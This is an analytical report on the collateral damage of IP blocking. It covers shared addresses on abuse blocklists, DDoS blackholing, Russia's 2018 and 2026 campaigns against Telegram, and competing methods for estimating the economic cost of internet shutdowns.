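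Blocking data-centre addresses can affect people too. Cloud companies accounted for at least 12% of the massively shared IPv4 traffic, and about four-fifths of that came from addresses with several kinds of client software, which suggests people were connecting through VPNs and corporate gateways.

### Where the bystanders live

Internet registries gave out the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, mainly to organisations in North America and Europe. Providers in countries that came online later have fewer addresses per customer, so they share each one among more customers. Giotsas and Fayed found the heaviest reliance on CGNAT in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. African addresses also showed the widest variety of client software, a sign that more people were behind each one.

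Akamai's data show a similar pattern. Massively shared addresses sent 54% of the IPv4 traffic from internet providers in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, compared with 29% in North America and 23% in Europe. In Somalia they sent 97% of all IPv4 traffic. Hsu and colleagues may underestimate sharing in regions where the CDN has fewer users, because an address's traffic there forms a smooth daily pattern only when more people share it.

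Someone who also has an IPv6 address may still be able to reach a site that blocks their IPv4 address, if the site supports IPv6. About half of the massively shared IPv4 traffic from internet providers came from networks where users also had IPv6. In Africa, less than 20% did. Mistakenly listing an address there is therefore likely to affect more people and leave them fewer ways around the block.

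The share of IPv4 traffic from massively shared addresses also rose from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025. The average mistaken listing therefore probably affects more people now. Neither provider study examined published blocklists, so the 2020 figures remain the best available on how many lists contain shared addresses.

### Blackholing an attacked address

A network can also cut off an address to protect itself from traffic sent to that address. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood one address with traffic, which may overwhelm the networks along the way. An affected network's operator can ask neighbouring networks to discard everything bound for that address, a practice called blackholing. Blackholing is aimed at the attack traffic, but it also harms the attacked server's owner and ordinary visitors.

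In *Down the Black Hole* (2019), Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues studied blackholing at a large European internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. Over 104 days, they recorded requests to start and stop blackholing, along with one in every 10,000 packets. Operators often lift a blackhole briefly to see whether the attack has ended, so the researchers merged requests for the same address less than ten minutes apart, reducing about 400,000 requests to 34,000 events.

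To estimate the collateral damage, the researchers had to separate visitors' packets from attack packets without seeing the contents of either. They used the traffic each address received outside these events, also excluding the ten minutes before each one. For each day, they noted the port that received the most traffic. A web server has the same busiest port almost every day, while a home computer's changes constantly. They divided the number of different busiest ports by the number of days, which gives 0.05 for a server that used one port for 20 days and 1 for a computer whose busiest port was different every day. This ratio identified about 1,000 servers and 4,000 home or office machines. During an event, the researchers counted packets to a server's usual ports as possible legitimate traffic.

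Such packets appeared in about 300 events. The largest count was about a million sampled packets, or roughly ten billion in all. These counts are upper limits for the servers they cover, because they may include attack traffic sent to the same port that visitors use. The whole exchange may have had more than 300 such events. The method needs traffic on at least 20 days, which excluded 70% of the blackholed addresses, and it cannot recognise normal traffic to home computers, which outnumbered servers by four to one.

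Blackholing was also less complete than requested. On average, neighbouring networks discarded only half of the packets sent to blackholed addresses, probably because many routers reject instructions for a single address. Whether a visitor could reach the server therefore depended on which network carried their traffic. An exposure estimate that assumed every network complied would have been about twice the observed packet loss.

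Much of the loss was avoidable, because most of the attacks used a few known protocols whose servers send large replies to small requests, which lets an attacker direct a flood at someone else. Nawrocki and colleagues simulated discarding only packets from those protocols. In 90% of the events with traffic data and a surge beforehand, this would have been enough, and ordinary web traffic could have continued. They also found blackholes that operators had probably set up by hand and then forgotten. As with Piracy Shield's permanent blocks, the next customer to receive such an address would inherit the block.

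### Why censorship data rarely show these losses

When a state orders a block, many users of the same provider lose access to the same site. An abuse blocklist takes effect at thousands of private servers, each refusing certain visitors. If an OONI volunteer has a listed address, a site that uses the list may refuse the volunteer but accept the control server, and the software will record an anomaly. Other volunteers on the same network, with other addresses, will still reach the site. An analyst who follows OONI's advice to look for failures across the network will then discard the anomaly as noise, so the check that filters out false alarms about censorship also excludes bystanders affected by the blocklist.

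Censored Planet's tests start from the project's own machines, so they don't show whether a server would refuse connections from an address on a blocklist. The packet-counter method behind Augur can show whether one machine accepts another's packets, but it has to test each pair separately. The average blocklist in the 2020 study held about 30,000 addresses, so checking how 1,000 servers treated them would take 30 million tests.

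Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 operators in 2019 and found that 85% used blocklists from outside their organisation. 59% blocked traffic directly on the basis of a listing, while about 35% fed the lists into a system that weighed other evidence. Roughly 70% also kept their own lists, which outsiders cannot inspect. Only 34 operators answered the questions about shared and reassigned addresses, of whom 19 thought CGNAT made blocklists less accurate and 26 thought reassignment did. APNIC describes operators as "largely in the dark" about how well the lists work. The researchers recruited through operators' mailing lists, so the percentages may not be typical.

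Operators have reasons to accept this uncertainty. Ramanathan (2020), in *Improving the Accuracy of Blocklists by Aggregation and Address Reuse Detection*, notes that a router can check addresses at full speed, which makes blocklists useful as an emergency response to a large or unfamiliar attack. Ramanathan and colleagues accept collateral damage during a flood and advise operators to keep blocking all the listed addresses. For spam, they recommend greylisting shared addresses, which means temporarily refusing a message so that a legitimate mail server can send it again.

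To count the users behind a blocklisted address, an operator has to know which addresses people share. Ramanathan and colleagues published a list of those they had found, but such lists go out of date as providers rearrange their networks. RFC 9977, a technical standard published in May 2026, gives providers a way to report shared address ranges themselves. Hsu and colleagues say it is unclear how widely providers will adopt it.

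## Russia's campaigns against Telegram in 2018 and 2026

In April 2018 Roskomnadzor ordered Russian internet providers to block the messaging app Telegram. Within a week the order covered about 19 million IP addresses, most of them at foreign cloud companies. In 2026 the agency tried again, using filtering systems it runs itself. The 2018 campaign left a detailed record of what providers had to block, but almost no measurements of the damage. During the 2026 campaign, shoppers could see that banks had stopped taking payments, but outsiders can't read the filters' rules and so can't show that filtering was the cause.

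### From a court order to 19 million addresses

Counter-terrorism amendments passed in 2016 require messaging services in Russia to give the authorities the means to decode users' messages. Telegram refused, and on 13 April 2018 Roskomnadzor obtained a court order to shut it down, as Human Rights Watch's *Russia’s Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018) recounts. That weekend Telegram moved part of its service to Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The app could then use a different cloud address each time a user connected.

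Before the Telegram block, Roskomnadzor had needed a year to block Zello, another messenger that had moved to the cloud, according to a newspaper report cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russian internet disrupted by war with Telegram, Facebook, Amazon and Google warned* (2018). The network researcher Evdokimov (2018) writes in *Russia vs. Telegram* that on 23 March an activist published a leaked letter about Zello, in which Roskomnadzor planned to block 36 subnets, or ranges of neighbouring addresses, at Amazon and other companies. These subnets held about 15 million addresses, so the scale of the April block was foreseeable more than three weeks ahead.

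Evdokimov reconstructed the first day of blocking, Monday 16 April, from the register. At 11:39 Moscow time Roskomnadzor listed about 8,000 of Telegram's own addresses. At 17:58 it added several Amazon subnets. At 18:33 it added a small range of Telegram addresses that it had left out that morning. At 20:21 it added another Amazon subnet and a much larger one from Google, but Telegram kept working throughout.

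The numbers grew so fast because of how subnets work. An IPv4 address consists of 32 binary digits, and a subnet written as /16 contains every address that shares the same first 16. The other 16 digits can vary, which gives 2^16 or 65,536 addresses. Each step down in the number after the slash doubles the size, so a /10 holds 2^22 addresses, or about 4.2 million. Meduza's *Russia’s state censor blocks hundreds of thousands of IP addresses* (2018) described the subnets that Roskomnadzor added that evening:

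| Owner | Subnets | Addresses in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Four /15 | 131,072 | 524,288 |
| Amazon | One /14 | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Google | One /12 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Both | Six | | 1,835,008 |

The total exactly matches the figure UNIAN reported. According to Roskomsvoboda, the register covered 106,000 addresses before the campaign, so six new entries multiplied the number of addresses covered about eighteenfold.

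By the next day the number of blocked IP addresses had reached almost 16 million, according to Meduza's *Russia's federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram*. On 19 April CircleID's *Russia Wipes Out Over 17 Million IP Addresses* (2018) put it above 17 million. On 20 April Juri's *Russian government blocked 18mln IPs at 20/04/2018* (2018), a message to other members of Europe's address registry, gave 18.858 million and listed subnets at Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OVH, Hetzner and DigitalOcean. The "close to 20mn" that bne IntelliNews reported the same day appears to have been rounded up, because Evdokimov puts the peak at about 19 million on 22 April, almost 0.5% of all IPv4 addresses.

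The total then fell in steps. It was still almost 18 million on 26 April, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018). By Evdokimov's figures, it dropped to 15 million on 28 April, which he links to protests, then to 11 million on 8 May and 3.7 million on 8 June. He marks his explanations for the May and June cuts with question marks. Telegram mostly worked in Russia at the start of the campaign and still worked half a year later, so the block combined very large overblocking with almost complete underblocking.

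### How outsiders counted the addresses

Outsiders could follow the campaign almost hour by hour because Roskomnadzor has to tell thousands of providers what to block. It updates the register at least hourly and distributes it as a digitally signed file that providers' systems download automatically. Copies leak, and activists have posted successive versions on GitHub since November 2012. In April 2018 new websites calculated totals from such copies, and Meduza's *Here's how many IP addresses Russia has blocked* (2018) directed readers to one of them.

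The leaked copies are reliable. For *Decentralized Control* (2020), Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues obtained five copies with Roskomnadzor's digital signature and compared each with the leaked GitHub version from the same time. In each comparison, more than 99% of the entries found in either version appeared in both.

Some subnets on the 2018 list lay inside others, so a tracker has to merge overlapping ranges before counting addresses. In Evdokimov's three examples, a /10 contained a separately listed /13, one /11 contained another /13, and a second /11 contained a /15. Adding up all six would count about 1.2 million addresses twice. The three larger subnets alone cover 8,388,608 addresses, or 44% of the peak, so a few entries can produce a total in the millions.

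Copies of the register could also lag behind the official file. On 19 April Slobodyanyuk (2018), in *Massive IP blockings in Russia*, warned other network engineers that an address missing from the lists might still be blocked. Users had reported two DigitalOcean subnets as unreachable, although the list he had seen did not include them. Meduza's *The Real Russia. Today* (2018) had found both subnets in a copy of the register from late on 18 April, so he had probably seen an older or incomplete copy.

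The register also records the legal basis of each entry. Meduza found that the Amazon subnets were listed under a decision by the prosecutor general's office that was technically unrelated to the court order against Telegram. Human Rights Watch objected that the court order did not entitle the regulator to disrupt other lawful services.

The simplest explanation for the cloud blocks is that Roskomnadzor was following Telegram from one address to the next. Evdokimov suspects that it also wanted to pressure the cloud companies into expelling Telegram. Alexander Zharov, the head of Roskomnadzor, lent this some support when he said that Amazon and Google would have to decide whether they wanted to work in Russia. If pressure was the aim, the losses of other cloud customers were part of the method and not an accident. They still count as overblocking, because the target was Telegram either way.

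### Addresses counted, harm reported

The 19 million figure is an exposure estimate that counts only addresses. Nobody seems to have published a study that joins the 2018 register to DNS or traffic data, as researchers later did for Italy and Spain. Evdokimov's talk comes closest, with a figure of about 34,000 affected services under .ru, .рф and .su, but it gives no method. Old versions of the register still exist, so anyone with archived DNS data from April 2018 could do the join.

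If the 34,000 is roughly right, there was one such service for every 560 blocked addresses. That ratio is low, but blocking cloud companies often affects few domains per address. In Spain, OONI found only 2.7 affected domains per blocked address on Amazon's main network, even though its list included domains under every top-level domain. Many cloud addresses host no website. Some are not assigned to a customer at a given moment, and others run back-end services for apps and devices.

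Those unseen parts are why a join would also miss much of the damage. Meduza's *The damage done* listed dozens of services that had failed since the campaign began. Its examples include:

- The Russian Association of Motor Insurers sold a quarter of its usual number of policies on 23 April, because its site relied on Google's reCAPTCHA service to keep out bots.
- Some 3D dental scanners stopped working because they could not reach the cloud servers that check their licences.
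- The app of the car-sharing company Delimobil still ran, but its Google maps no longer loaded.
- Coub, a video site, switched off its spam protection when reCAPTCHA failed, and spammers reportedly registered thousands of fake accounts.

The insurers' site could have had an address outside the blocked subnets, in which case a researcher who looked up only its domain would have recorded no damage. To find such losses, the researcher would have to load each page and check the address of every outside component it uses. For scanners and apps, they would have to record the device's traffic.

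Meduza warned that it could not verify the cause of any of these failures, only that they began after the blocking did. Several are weak cases. The grocery chain O'Key blamed its data provider, Beeline, when its online checkout failed for about half of 17 April, and the makers of the Lingvo dictionary had reported no outage. In the Human Rights Watch account, the writer could not open Amazon's site, Google Search or her airline's check-in page herself, but she heard about failures with train tickets, wire transfers and cash machines from friends and strangers. These reports show which kinds of service could depend on a blocked address, but they cannot be added up to a total. People also probably blamed Roskomnadzor for some ordinary faults in those weeks and overlooked small sites that the blocking had made unreachable.

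The insurers' figure is the closest to a measured loss because it compares sales with a normal level, but it covers only one day and was supplied by the association.

### What the regulator denied and what it admitted

On 17 April Roskomnadzor complained about "unverified reports" that it had cut off unrelated services, and opened a hotline where people could report such outages. bne IntelliNews reports that the agency dismissed accounts of problems at Viber, Xbox, Volvo dealerships, banks and retail chains as inaccurate. On 19 April Meduza reported that the agency still denied any collateral damage, although an adviser to President Putin had called on it to apologise.

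Zharov had gone further the day before in an interview with the newspaper *Izvestia*, which Vasilyeva and Ebel (2018) summarise in *Russia takes heavy hand to internet to block messaging app*, an Associated Press report. He said that Russia was blocking 18 networks used by Amazon and Google, and admitted that some contained over half a million addresses used by unrelated "law-abiding companies".

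Zharov conceded that companies were exposed to the blocking, while the agency denied that it disrupted their services. Both claims could be true, but it is unlikely because companies would have had to use half a million blocked addresses without any of their Russian users noticing.

Some of Roskomnadzor's more specific denials could be tested. The agency said it had not blocked the addresses of Google Play, Google Drive or google.ru. Google, like a CDN, returns different addresses in different places, so Evdokimov used a DNS feature that lets the person making a query specify the visitor's network. He collected the addresses Google would give users in different places and found dozens of them on the register. He also found addresses of the social network VKontakte and the Russian internet company Yandex, although the agency had said that no significant services were affected. He presumes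 Roskomnadzor listed these by mistake. This check requires only public DNS and a copy of the register, and it produces firmer evidence than complaints do.

### Catchpoint's tests

Catchpoint's *From Russia With Love* (2018) is one of the few sources with connection measurements from the campaign. Catchpoint, which monitors the performance of online services, plotted how long its tests in Russia took to connect to Google's and Amazon's clouds. Connection times rose sharply in April. Amazon's services "took a big hit" in several cities, while Google's did better. On 29 April, a day after the first large cut to the register, performance was still fluctuating but seemed to be improving.

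Catchpoint observed that cloud services became harder to reach, and the results varied between providers, as one would expect if each enforced the register in its own way. But it published graphs but no numbers, so readers cannot tell how many tests failed. It also chose which services to test, so its results give little indication of what proportion of cloud customers lost Russian visitors. It attributes the spike to the blocks based on the timing and the differences between providers, but shows no control measurement from outside Russia.

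### Why the register did not show what each provider blocked

Before 2019, Russian law specified what providers had to block but not how. Ramesh and colleagues tested the result a year after the Telegram campaign. They took the signed register of 24 April 2019, which by then had only 39 subnets, and excluded eight in which no address responded from outside Russia. They tried to connect to every address in the other 31 from six servers in Russian data centres and 14 home connections.

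One data-centre server could not reach any address in the 31 subnets, and one home connection could not reach any in 27 of them. Only one subnet was completely blocked from another server, and none were from seven of the 20 vantage points. The median was two completely blocked subnets. The test is strict, since a subnet of 65,536 addresses does not count as completely blocked if even one is reachable. Even so, customers of different providers could have had very different access to the internet under the same register.

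The addresses that Roskomnadzor had listed one by one showed a similar pattern, with more than half unreachable from four of the six data-centre servers but from only one of the 14 homes. Homes saw far more blocking by domain name, and in nine of them more than 90% of the listed domains would not open. If home providers also preferred to block by name in 2018, household users escaped part of the damage that the address count implies. But Telegram's app connected to addresses that Roskomnadzor could list only by number, so providers that normally filtered by name could not easily do so for the app. Nobody published a comparable test from April 2018.

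Fines gave providers a reason to satisfy the regulator's monitoring instead of obeying the law. Roskomnadzor checks compliance with devices called Revizor ("inspector"), which sit on providers' networks and try to open blocked sites. Evdokimov describes some providers that put the device in a sandbox, separate from their real customers, and others that just did their best to comply. Measurements from RIPE Atlas devices showed one case of delayed compliance. Meduza relayed a newspaper report that the mass blocking of April 2018 had disabled Revizor, but officials denied it.

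Some providers blocked more than the register contained. The register's addresses were often out of date, while Revizor looked up the current ones in DNS, so to avoid fines, providers began feeding DNS answers for listed domains straight into their filters. This let the owner of a listed domain make providers block Telegram in June 2017, and the same weakness caused routers to fail on 14 March 2018. Evdokimov also traced cases in which someone used a private proxy on the Moscow metro's network, strangers scanned the proxy, and some providers blocked access to it before it appeared on the register. He suspected that those providers had a second, private list.

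The register could therefore be wrong in both directions for any one provider.

### Central filters and the end of the published list

The failure of 2018 helps explain the Sovereign RuNet law, which took effect in November 2019. The law requires centrally controlled equipment on providers' networks, as Michigan Engineering's *How Russia’s online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019) describes. These devices, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU ("technical means of countering threats"), inspect the contents of packets. Roskomnadzor can change their rules itself, so it no longer depends on each provider's equipment or willingness to block.

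*TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) found that Russia went from the idea of TSPU devices to deploying them in three years, and that about 70% of the devices had at most two routers between them and the user. A filter at the border handles only traffic that enters or leaves the country, but devices this close to users can also filter traffic between two Russian addresses, so a faulty rule can cut Russians off from Russian banks.

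Central control should make blocking more uniform, which would remove one source of error in exposure estimates. But Roskomnadzor can apply a rule to the devices without entering it in the register, so researchers may have no list to start from. They would then have to infer the rules by sending test traffic before the rules are lifted, as others did in Turkmenistan and China.

### The campaign of 2026

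Russia partly restricted calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025. On 9 and 10 February 2026 users reported widespread problems with Telegram, with more than 10,000 complaints in a day. Ведомости's *Роскомнадзор сообщил, что продолжит ограничивать Telegram* (2026) ("Roskomnadzor says it will keep restricting Telegram") reports that the agency promised further restrictions on messengers that broke Russian law. The agency did not say it was slowing Telegram, but sources told the news outlet RBC that it was. According to *Как държавната цензура "счупи" платежните системи и Русия се върна в 90-те* (2026), from the Bulgarian business site Money.bg, mass blocking began in mid-March and the authorities planned a complete ban for April.

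This time Telegram's users mostly got around the block with VPNs. Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder, says that 65 million Russians still use the app daily this way. The authorities then targeted VPNs, which many companies also use to connect their offices and systems. Money.bg reports that Roskomnadzor restricted more than 400 VPN services in the first months of the year.

On 3 April 2026, several large banks, including Sberbank, VTB and T-Bank, had outages, and card terminals in shops stopped working. Charter97's *Блокировка VPN в России вызвала массовый сбой в платежной системе* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Moscow metro let passengers through without paying and that a regional zoo asked visitors for cash.

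The next day, Durov blamed the VPN blocking for the bank outage. *Russia's VPN crackdown caused bank outage, says Telegram founder*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, adds that unnamed industry sources told The Bell and other Russian media that the regulator's filtering systems may have been overloaded. The authorities had not commented.

The Centre for Countering Disinformation, part of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, made a separate claim around 8 April. According to the Ukrainian outlet inshe.tv, it said that banking apps, energy companies' sites and the state services portal had been down for a second day because Roskomnadzor's algorithms had mistaken legitimate requests for disguised VPN traffic. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the centre exists to influence what people believe about it. The Bloomberg and Reuters accounts cover 3 April and do not confirm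 that the state portal failed.

The last column of the table lists the distinct result that would favour each proposed cause, assuming that testers had been measuring at the time.

| Proposed cause | Who proposes it | Evidence offered | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded filters | Unnamed industry sources | Their word, and the timing | Many unrelated services slow or fail behind the same devices, mostly at busy hours |
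| Filters misread bank traffic as VPN traffic | The Ukrainian centre | None published | Only connections of certain kinds fail, whatever the load |
| Filters cut a private VPN link between banks or payment firms | Money.bg, as a guess | None | Bank sites load normally, but payments fail on every network |
| Ordinary fault at a bank or processor | Nobody in these reports | None | The service also fails from networks without the filters |

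Durov's version fits any of the first three rows. He has an obvious interest in blaming the censor, and his post gave only the sequence of events. The industry sources are better placed to know what happened, but they are anonymous and spoke only of a possible cause. The strongest circumstantial evidence for filtering is that several competing banks had outages at the same time, on a day when the authorities were reportedly tightening VPN blocks. This is not conclusive, because banks also share payment systems that can fail for other reasons.

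No one appears to have published an OONI study or other network measurement of the April failures. OONI's ordinary data may not settle the matter, since its website test checks whether a bank's page loads, not whether a card payment goes through.

Two other policies make failures in 2026 harder to attribute. The first is deliberate shutdowns of mobile internet, during which only services on a government list stay reachable. Money.bg reports that 83 regions had at least one shutdown between May 2025 and early April 2026, and that in Belgorod, Kursk and Rostov they occurred on more than 70% of days. By June, some Russians had gone back to cash and paper maps, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026). A count of failed banking apps in a region with shutdowns would combine their effects with those of blocking.

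The second is that the government pressed Russian platforms to refuse customers who connect through VPNs. The reported starting date was 15 April, so this should not explain the failures of 3 April unless some companies acted early. After that date, a service might itself refuse VPN users, and testers could mistake this for filtering, as they can with abuse blocklists.

### The outage of 6 August 2026

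On 6 August, people across Russia lost access to shops, banks and other services at about the same time. Life.ru's *Массовый сбой Интернета в России 6 августа* (2026) ("Mass internet failure in Russia on 6 August") reports that complaints began around 13:00 Moscow time and that monitoring sites showed trouble at about 30 services by 13:40. Complaints about the online marketplace Ozon peaked at around 1,100 an hour. Access to sites varied by region and provider.

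The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *У Росії "ліг" ледь не весь інтернет* (2026) ("Almost the whole internet 'went down' in Russia") suggested that the authorities might have cut the connections on purpose. Its only argument was that so many different platforms had failed at once. A telecoms source told *Forbes* that the CDN Akamai might be responsible, a claim Life.ru considers unproven. Rostelecom then confirmed a 29-minute technical fault on its network and said by 15:22 that everything was working normally.

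Rostelecom's statement is the best evidence available, because it admits fault and nobody else has produced data. It also explains why unrelated services failed together without any blocking, since their customers' traffic passed through the same network. But the timing of the fault remains unclear. BlackSeaNews' *В российском Рунете произошел масштабный сбой* (2026) ("A large-scale failure has occurred in the Russian internet") relays data in which complaints peaked between 13:30 and 14:00. If the fault began when the first complaints did, it would have ended at about 13:30, before most people reported it. People may have been slow to complain, or the fault may have started after the first complaints.

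Rostelecom did not say what had broken. Its network must carry the regulator's filtering devices, so "a technical fault at Rostelecom" could in principle include a fault in one of them, but nobody has offered evidence that it did. Unless such evidence appears, researchers should count 6 August as an ordinary failure and exclude that day's complaints from any total for the campaign against Telegram.

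## Turning lost sites into a cost

Whether a filter or a broken router cuts off a service, the loss to its users depends on the same few things, and a count of domains contains none of them. To price the loss, a researcher has to know how many people would have used the service, how long it was gone, whether they could get the same thing elsewhere or later, and what else stopped working because of it. For one service, the loss is roughly

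loss = *n* × *v* × *h* × (1 − *r*) + *D*

where *n* is the number of uses per hour, *v* the value of each, *h* the hours lost, *r* the share of uses that people make up elsewhere or later, and *D* the losses of other services that depend on this one.

Suppose a match-day block cuts off an online shop for three hours. The shop normally gets 200 visits an hour, 2% of visits lead to an order, and it earns €10 on each order, so it stands to lose €120. If three-quarters of those buyers order after the match instead, it loses €30. If the rest buy from a rival, the shop's loss is the same, but the rival gains about as much and the country loses almost nothing.

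Nobody has these inputs for half a million sites, so the published estimates start from the whole economy and work down.

### Pricing a shutdown by its share of GDP

West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, priced 81 government shutdowns in 19 countries for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. For a shutdown of a whole country's internet, the formula amounts to

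cost = GDP × (days ÷ 365) × digital share × 2.54

The digital share is the part of GDP that comes from the internet economy. West took it from Boston Consulting Group projections, which ranged from 1.5% in Indonesia to 12.4% in Britain. West describes the last step only as adding a multiplier effect of 1.54, but the total in the paper's example of a week without internet in the United States is 2.54 times the direct loss. The multiplier comes from an estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere, and West applied it to dollars of output.

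The same formula covers regional shutdowns, scaled by the share of the population affected, and mobile shutdowns, scaled by the share of people with mobile subscriptions. When a government blocks an app, the formula replaces the digital share with 0.23% of GDP, an estimate of what free services added to the American economy in 2013.

The *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST), from the internet monitoring group NetBlocks, automates this kind of calculation for any country. It combines the Brookings formula with one that CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, devised for sub-Saharan Africa. The latest data update listed on its page, from November 2021, added figures for 2020.

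### NetLoss

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes access to the internet, released its NetLoss calculator in 2023. It is designed to detect the cost of a shutdown in countries' economic records rather than assume it. This is difficult because governments tend to shut down the internet during unrest, and unrest also harms the economy.

The Internet Society (2025) describes a model with two stages. The first predicts how many days of shutdown a country will have from its conflicts, its elections and whether it had a shutdown in the previous 12 months. The second relates the predicted days to GDP, allowing for inflation, education, urbanisation and the age of the population. The model assumes that elections and earlier shutdowns make a new shutdown more likely without affecting the economy in any other way. The second stage produces a coefficient, δ, for each extra day, and the calculator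 then computes

loss = δ × 100 × (GDP ÷ 365) × days × type share

The type share is the proportion of the year's shutdown events that were of the same type as the one in question.

The assumption behind the first stage is weak. The calculator builds on *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024), which relied on elections and on experts' ratings of each government's capacity to shut down the internet. Neither had a statistically significant effect on whether a shutdown occurred. An earlier shutdown was by far the strongest predictor, but a country that has had one may be poorer because of it, or because of how its government generally behaves. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem describe their results as correlations and say they cannot give causal estimates. When they added a measure of COVID-19 cases, the effect on GDP per person was no longer statistically significant.

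### The same day in Iran, priced twice

Iran cut off most of its population from the internet on 28 February 2026, when war began. Factnameh's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) has the figures needed to apply the GDP-share method to a day of that shutdown in April. The International Monetary Fund put annual GDP at $371.2 billion, or about $1,017 million a day, and an Iranian official put the digital economy's share at about 4%, which gives a direct loss of about $40.7 million a day. West's multiplier would raise it to $103 million.

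The Internet Society illustrates NetLoss with a δ of −0.0000085. Multiplying this by 100 gives a loss of 0.085% of a day's GDP, or $0.86 million for Iran, before the type share reduces it. The calculator uses a separate coefficient for each year and measures GDP at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for local prices. It gave about $1 million a day.

Both calculations above start from the same GDP, so the 47-fold gap between them comes entirely from the share assumed lost, 4% versus 0.085%. The GDP-share method assumes that the whole digital economy produces nothing while the internet is off and never makes up the lost output. NetLoss estimates the drop in a country's GDP over the whole year. That estimate leaves out purchases that people only postpone, and most of any loss that is small compared with the economy's normal fluctuations.

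The method's assumption is too strong for Iran. Mitchell's *Iran is Losing More than USD $1M GDP Daily from Blocking Internet* reports that domestic banking and government services stayed online during a seven-day national shutdown in November 2019. In April 2026 the authorities also began to reconnect selected businesses. But the 4% leaves out firms outside the digital sector that depend on the internet. The head of one large advertising company estimated that more than 90% of online publishers had lost at least 70% of their revenue.

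Other Iranian estimates are much closer to the GDP-share figure than to NetLoss. A member of the Chamber of Commerce put the direct damage at $30–40 million a day and the total, including indirect losses, at $70–80 million. The communications ministry's figure for the January shutdown was $32–38 million, depending on the exchange rate, but only a tenth of that fell on what it called the core of the digital economy. The head of an engineers' organisation estimated $20.6 million a day, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran's internet shutdown costing economy over $20 million daily*. These figures may not be independent. The ministry did not publish its calculation, and business groups benefit from high estimates. But a loss of $1 million, about 0.1% of a day's GDP, is hard to believe for a near-total shutdown.

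The Internet Society (2026) reached a similar view. On 1 June it removed NetLoss from its main navigation and country pages, citing the gap between the tool's figure for Iran and those reported in the media. It also advised caution in using the tool. It has not yet explained what caused the gap.

India shows how much the handling of units may matter.

| Estimate | Loss from one day's shutdown in India |
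|---|---|
| Internet Society's example for 2021, per day | $8.3 million |
| Tagat and colleagues, main text | $67.9 million |
| COST, as quoted by Tagat and colleagues | $1,431 million |
| Tagat and colleagues, appendix | $8,025 million |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of nearly 1,000, and both come from the NetLoss side. In the main text, Tagat and colleagues say a day of shutdown lowers GDP by 0.003 percentage points. In the appendix, they multiply GDP by 0.003, which is 0.3%, and then by the share of people online. This factor of 100 seems to explain most of the gap between their two Indian figures. The calculator's formula has a similar problem. If its δ describes the logarithm of a year's GDP, as the Internet Society's list of variables indicates, one day would cost India 0.00085% of annual output, or $87 million. The formula instead multiplies by 100 and divides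 by 365, without explanation, to get $24 million before applying the type share.

COST's figures are more consistent, largely because they never change with events. Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) quotes $37.4 million a day for Iran in January, and Al Jazeera's *24 ساعة بلا إنترنت.. كيف يشل انقطاع الشبكة اقتصاد الدول؟* ("24 hours without internet") gives the same figure from COST months later. Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026) reports a total of roughly 48 times that daily figure. The daily figure is the same on a firm's first day offline as on its forty-eighth, whether or not the government has reconnected the firm. COST may also overestimate losses. Al Jazeera reports $53.2 million for a day's shutdown in Pakistan, where a national research institute estimated $4.5 million.

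### Why neither method fits a partial block

Most of the internet still worked in Spain when providers blocked sites on match days, but neither method includes the share of sites or traffic that a block affects.

West's formula for apps comes closest, but it uses the same figure, 0.23% of GDP, whether a government blocks one app or all of them. That figure is an American estimate for Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, WhatsApp and Wikipedia together. The formula puts the cost of a Brazilian judge's one-day block of WhatsApp at $39 million, and the cost of Saudi Arabia's 45 days of restrictions on calling and messaging apps at $465 million. Such blocks account for 43% of West's worldwide total of $2.4 billion, so a large part of that total depends on a misapplied estimate.

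NetLoss distinguishes kinds of block only by their type share, which measures how common each kind was rather than how much it cut off. In the Internet Society's Indian example, 35% of the year's events were national or regional shutdowns, and a 10-day shutdown costs $83 million. Service blocking, the only other category in the data, would make up the remaining 65%. The formula therefore prices a 10-day block on a single service at $154 million, nearly twice as much as the shutdown. The Internet Society's *Netloss Calculator* page also warns that the tool does not distinguish national shutdowns from regional ones.

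Two estimates for Iran provide a check on the NetLoss calculator. Mitchell used it to estimate that 600 days of blocked services and mobile outages cost more than $720 million, or $1.2 million a day. That daily cost is slightly higher than the calculator's estimate for the near-total shutdown of 2026.

Multiplying the GDP-share result by the share of domains blocked, about 6% in Spain, would overstate the loss from the blocked sites because it assumes that each domain earns the same. Large companies often have addresses to themselves and escape such blocks. The calculation would also miss losses from services that fail because they depend on something blocked.

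### Sites that open but do not work

A site can open and still fail if a provider blocks a part the site loads from another company's server, as may have happened to Russia's motor insurers in 2018. For example, if the blocked server checks passwords for an online shop, the page opens but customers cannot log in.

Blocking a protocol or a widely used service has the same effect on many firms at once. According to *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever*, Iran's efforts to block VPNs and encrypted web connections can disrupt corporate payment systems, email and multi-factor authentication, the second check that many companies require at login. The Russian bank failures of April 2026 may have had a similar cause.

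OONI found that the blocked names in Spain included several endpoints of Amazon's S3, a file storage service. Sites and apps use S3 to store images, downloads and backups, often while hosting their own pages elsewhere. OONI also found registry.terraform.io blocked. Engineers use it to download components for Terraform, a program that sets up cloud servers. An engineer in Madrid who ran Terraform during a match might have been unable to install a component, even though all their company's sites were working and the same job would have succeeded on a server in Ireland.

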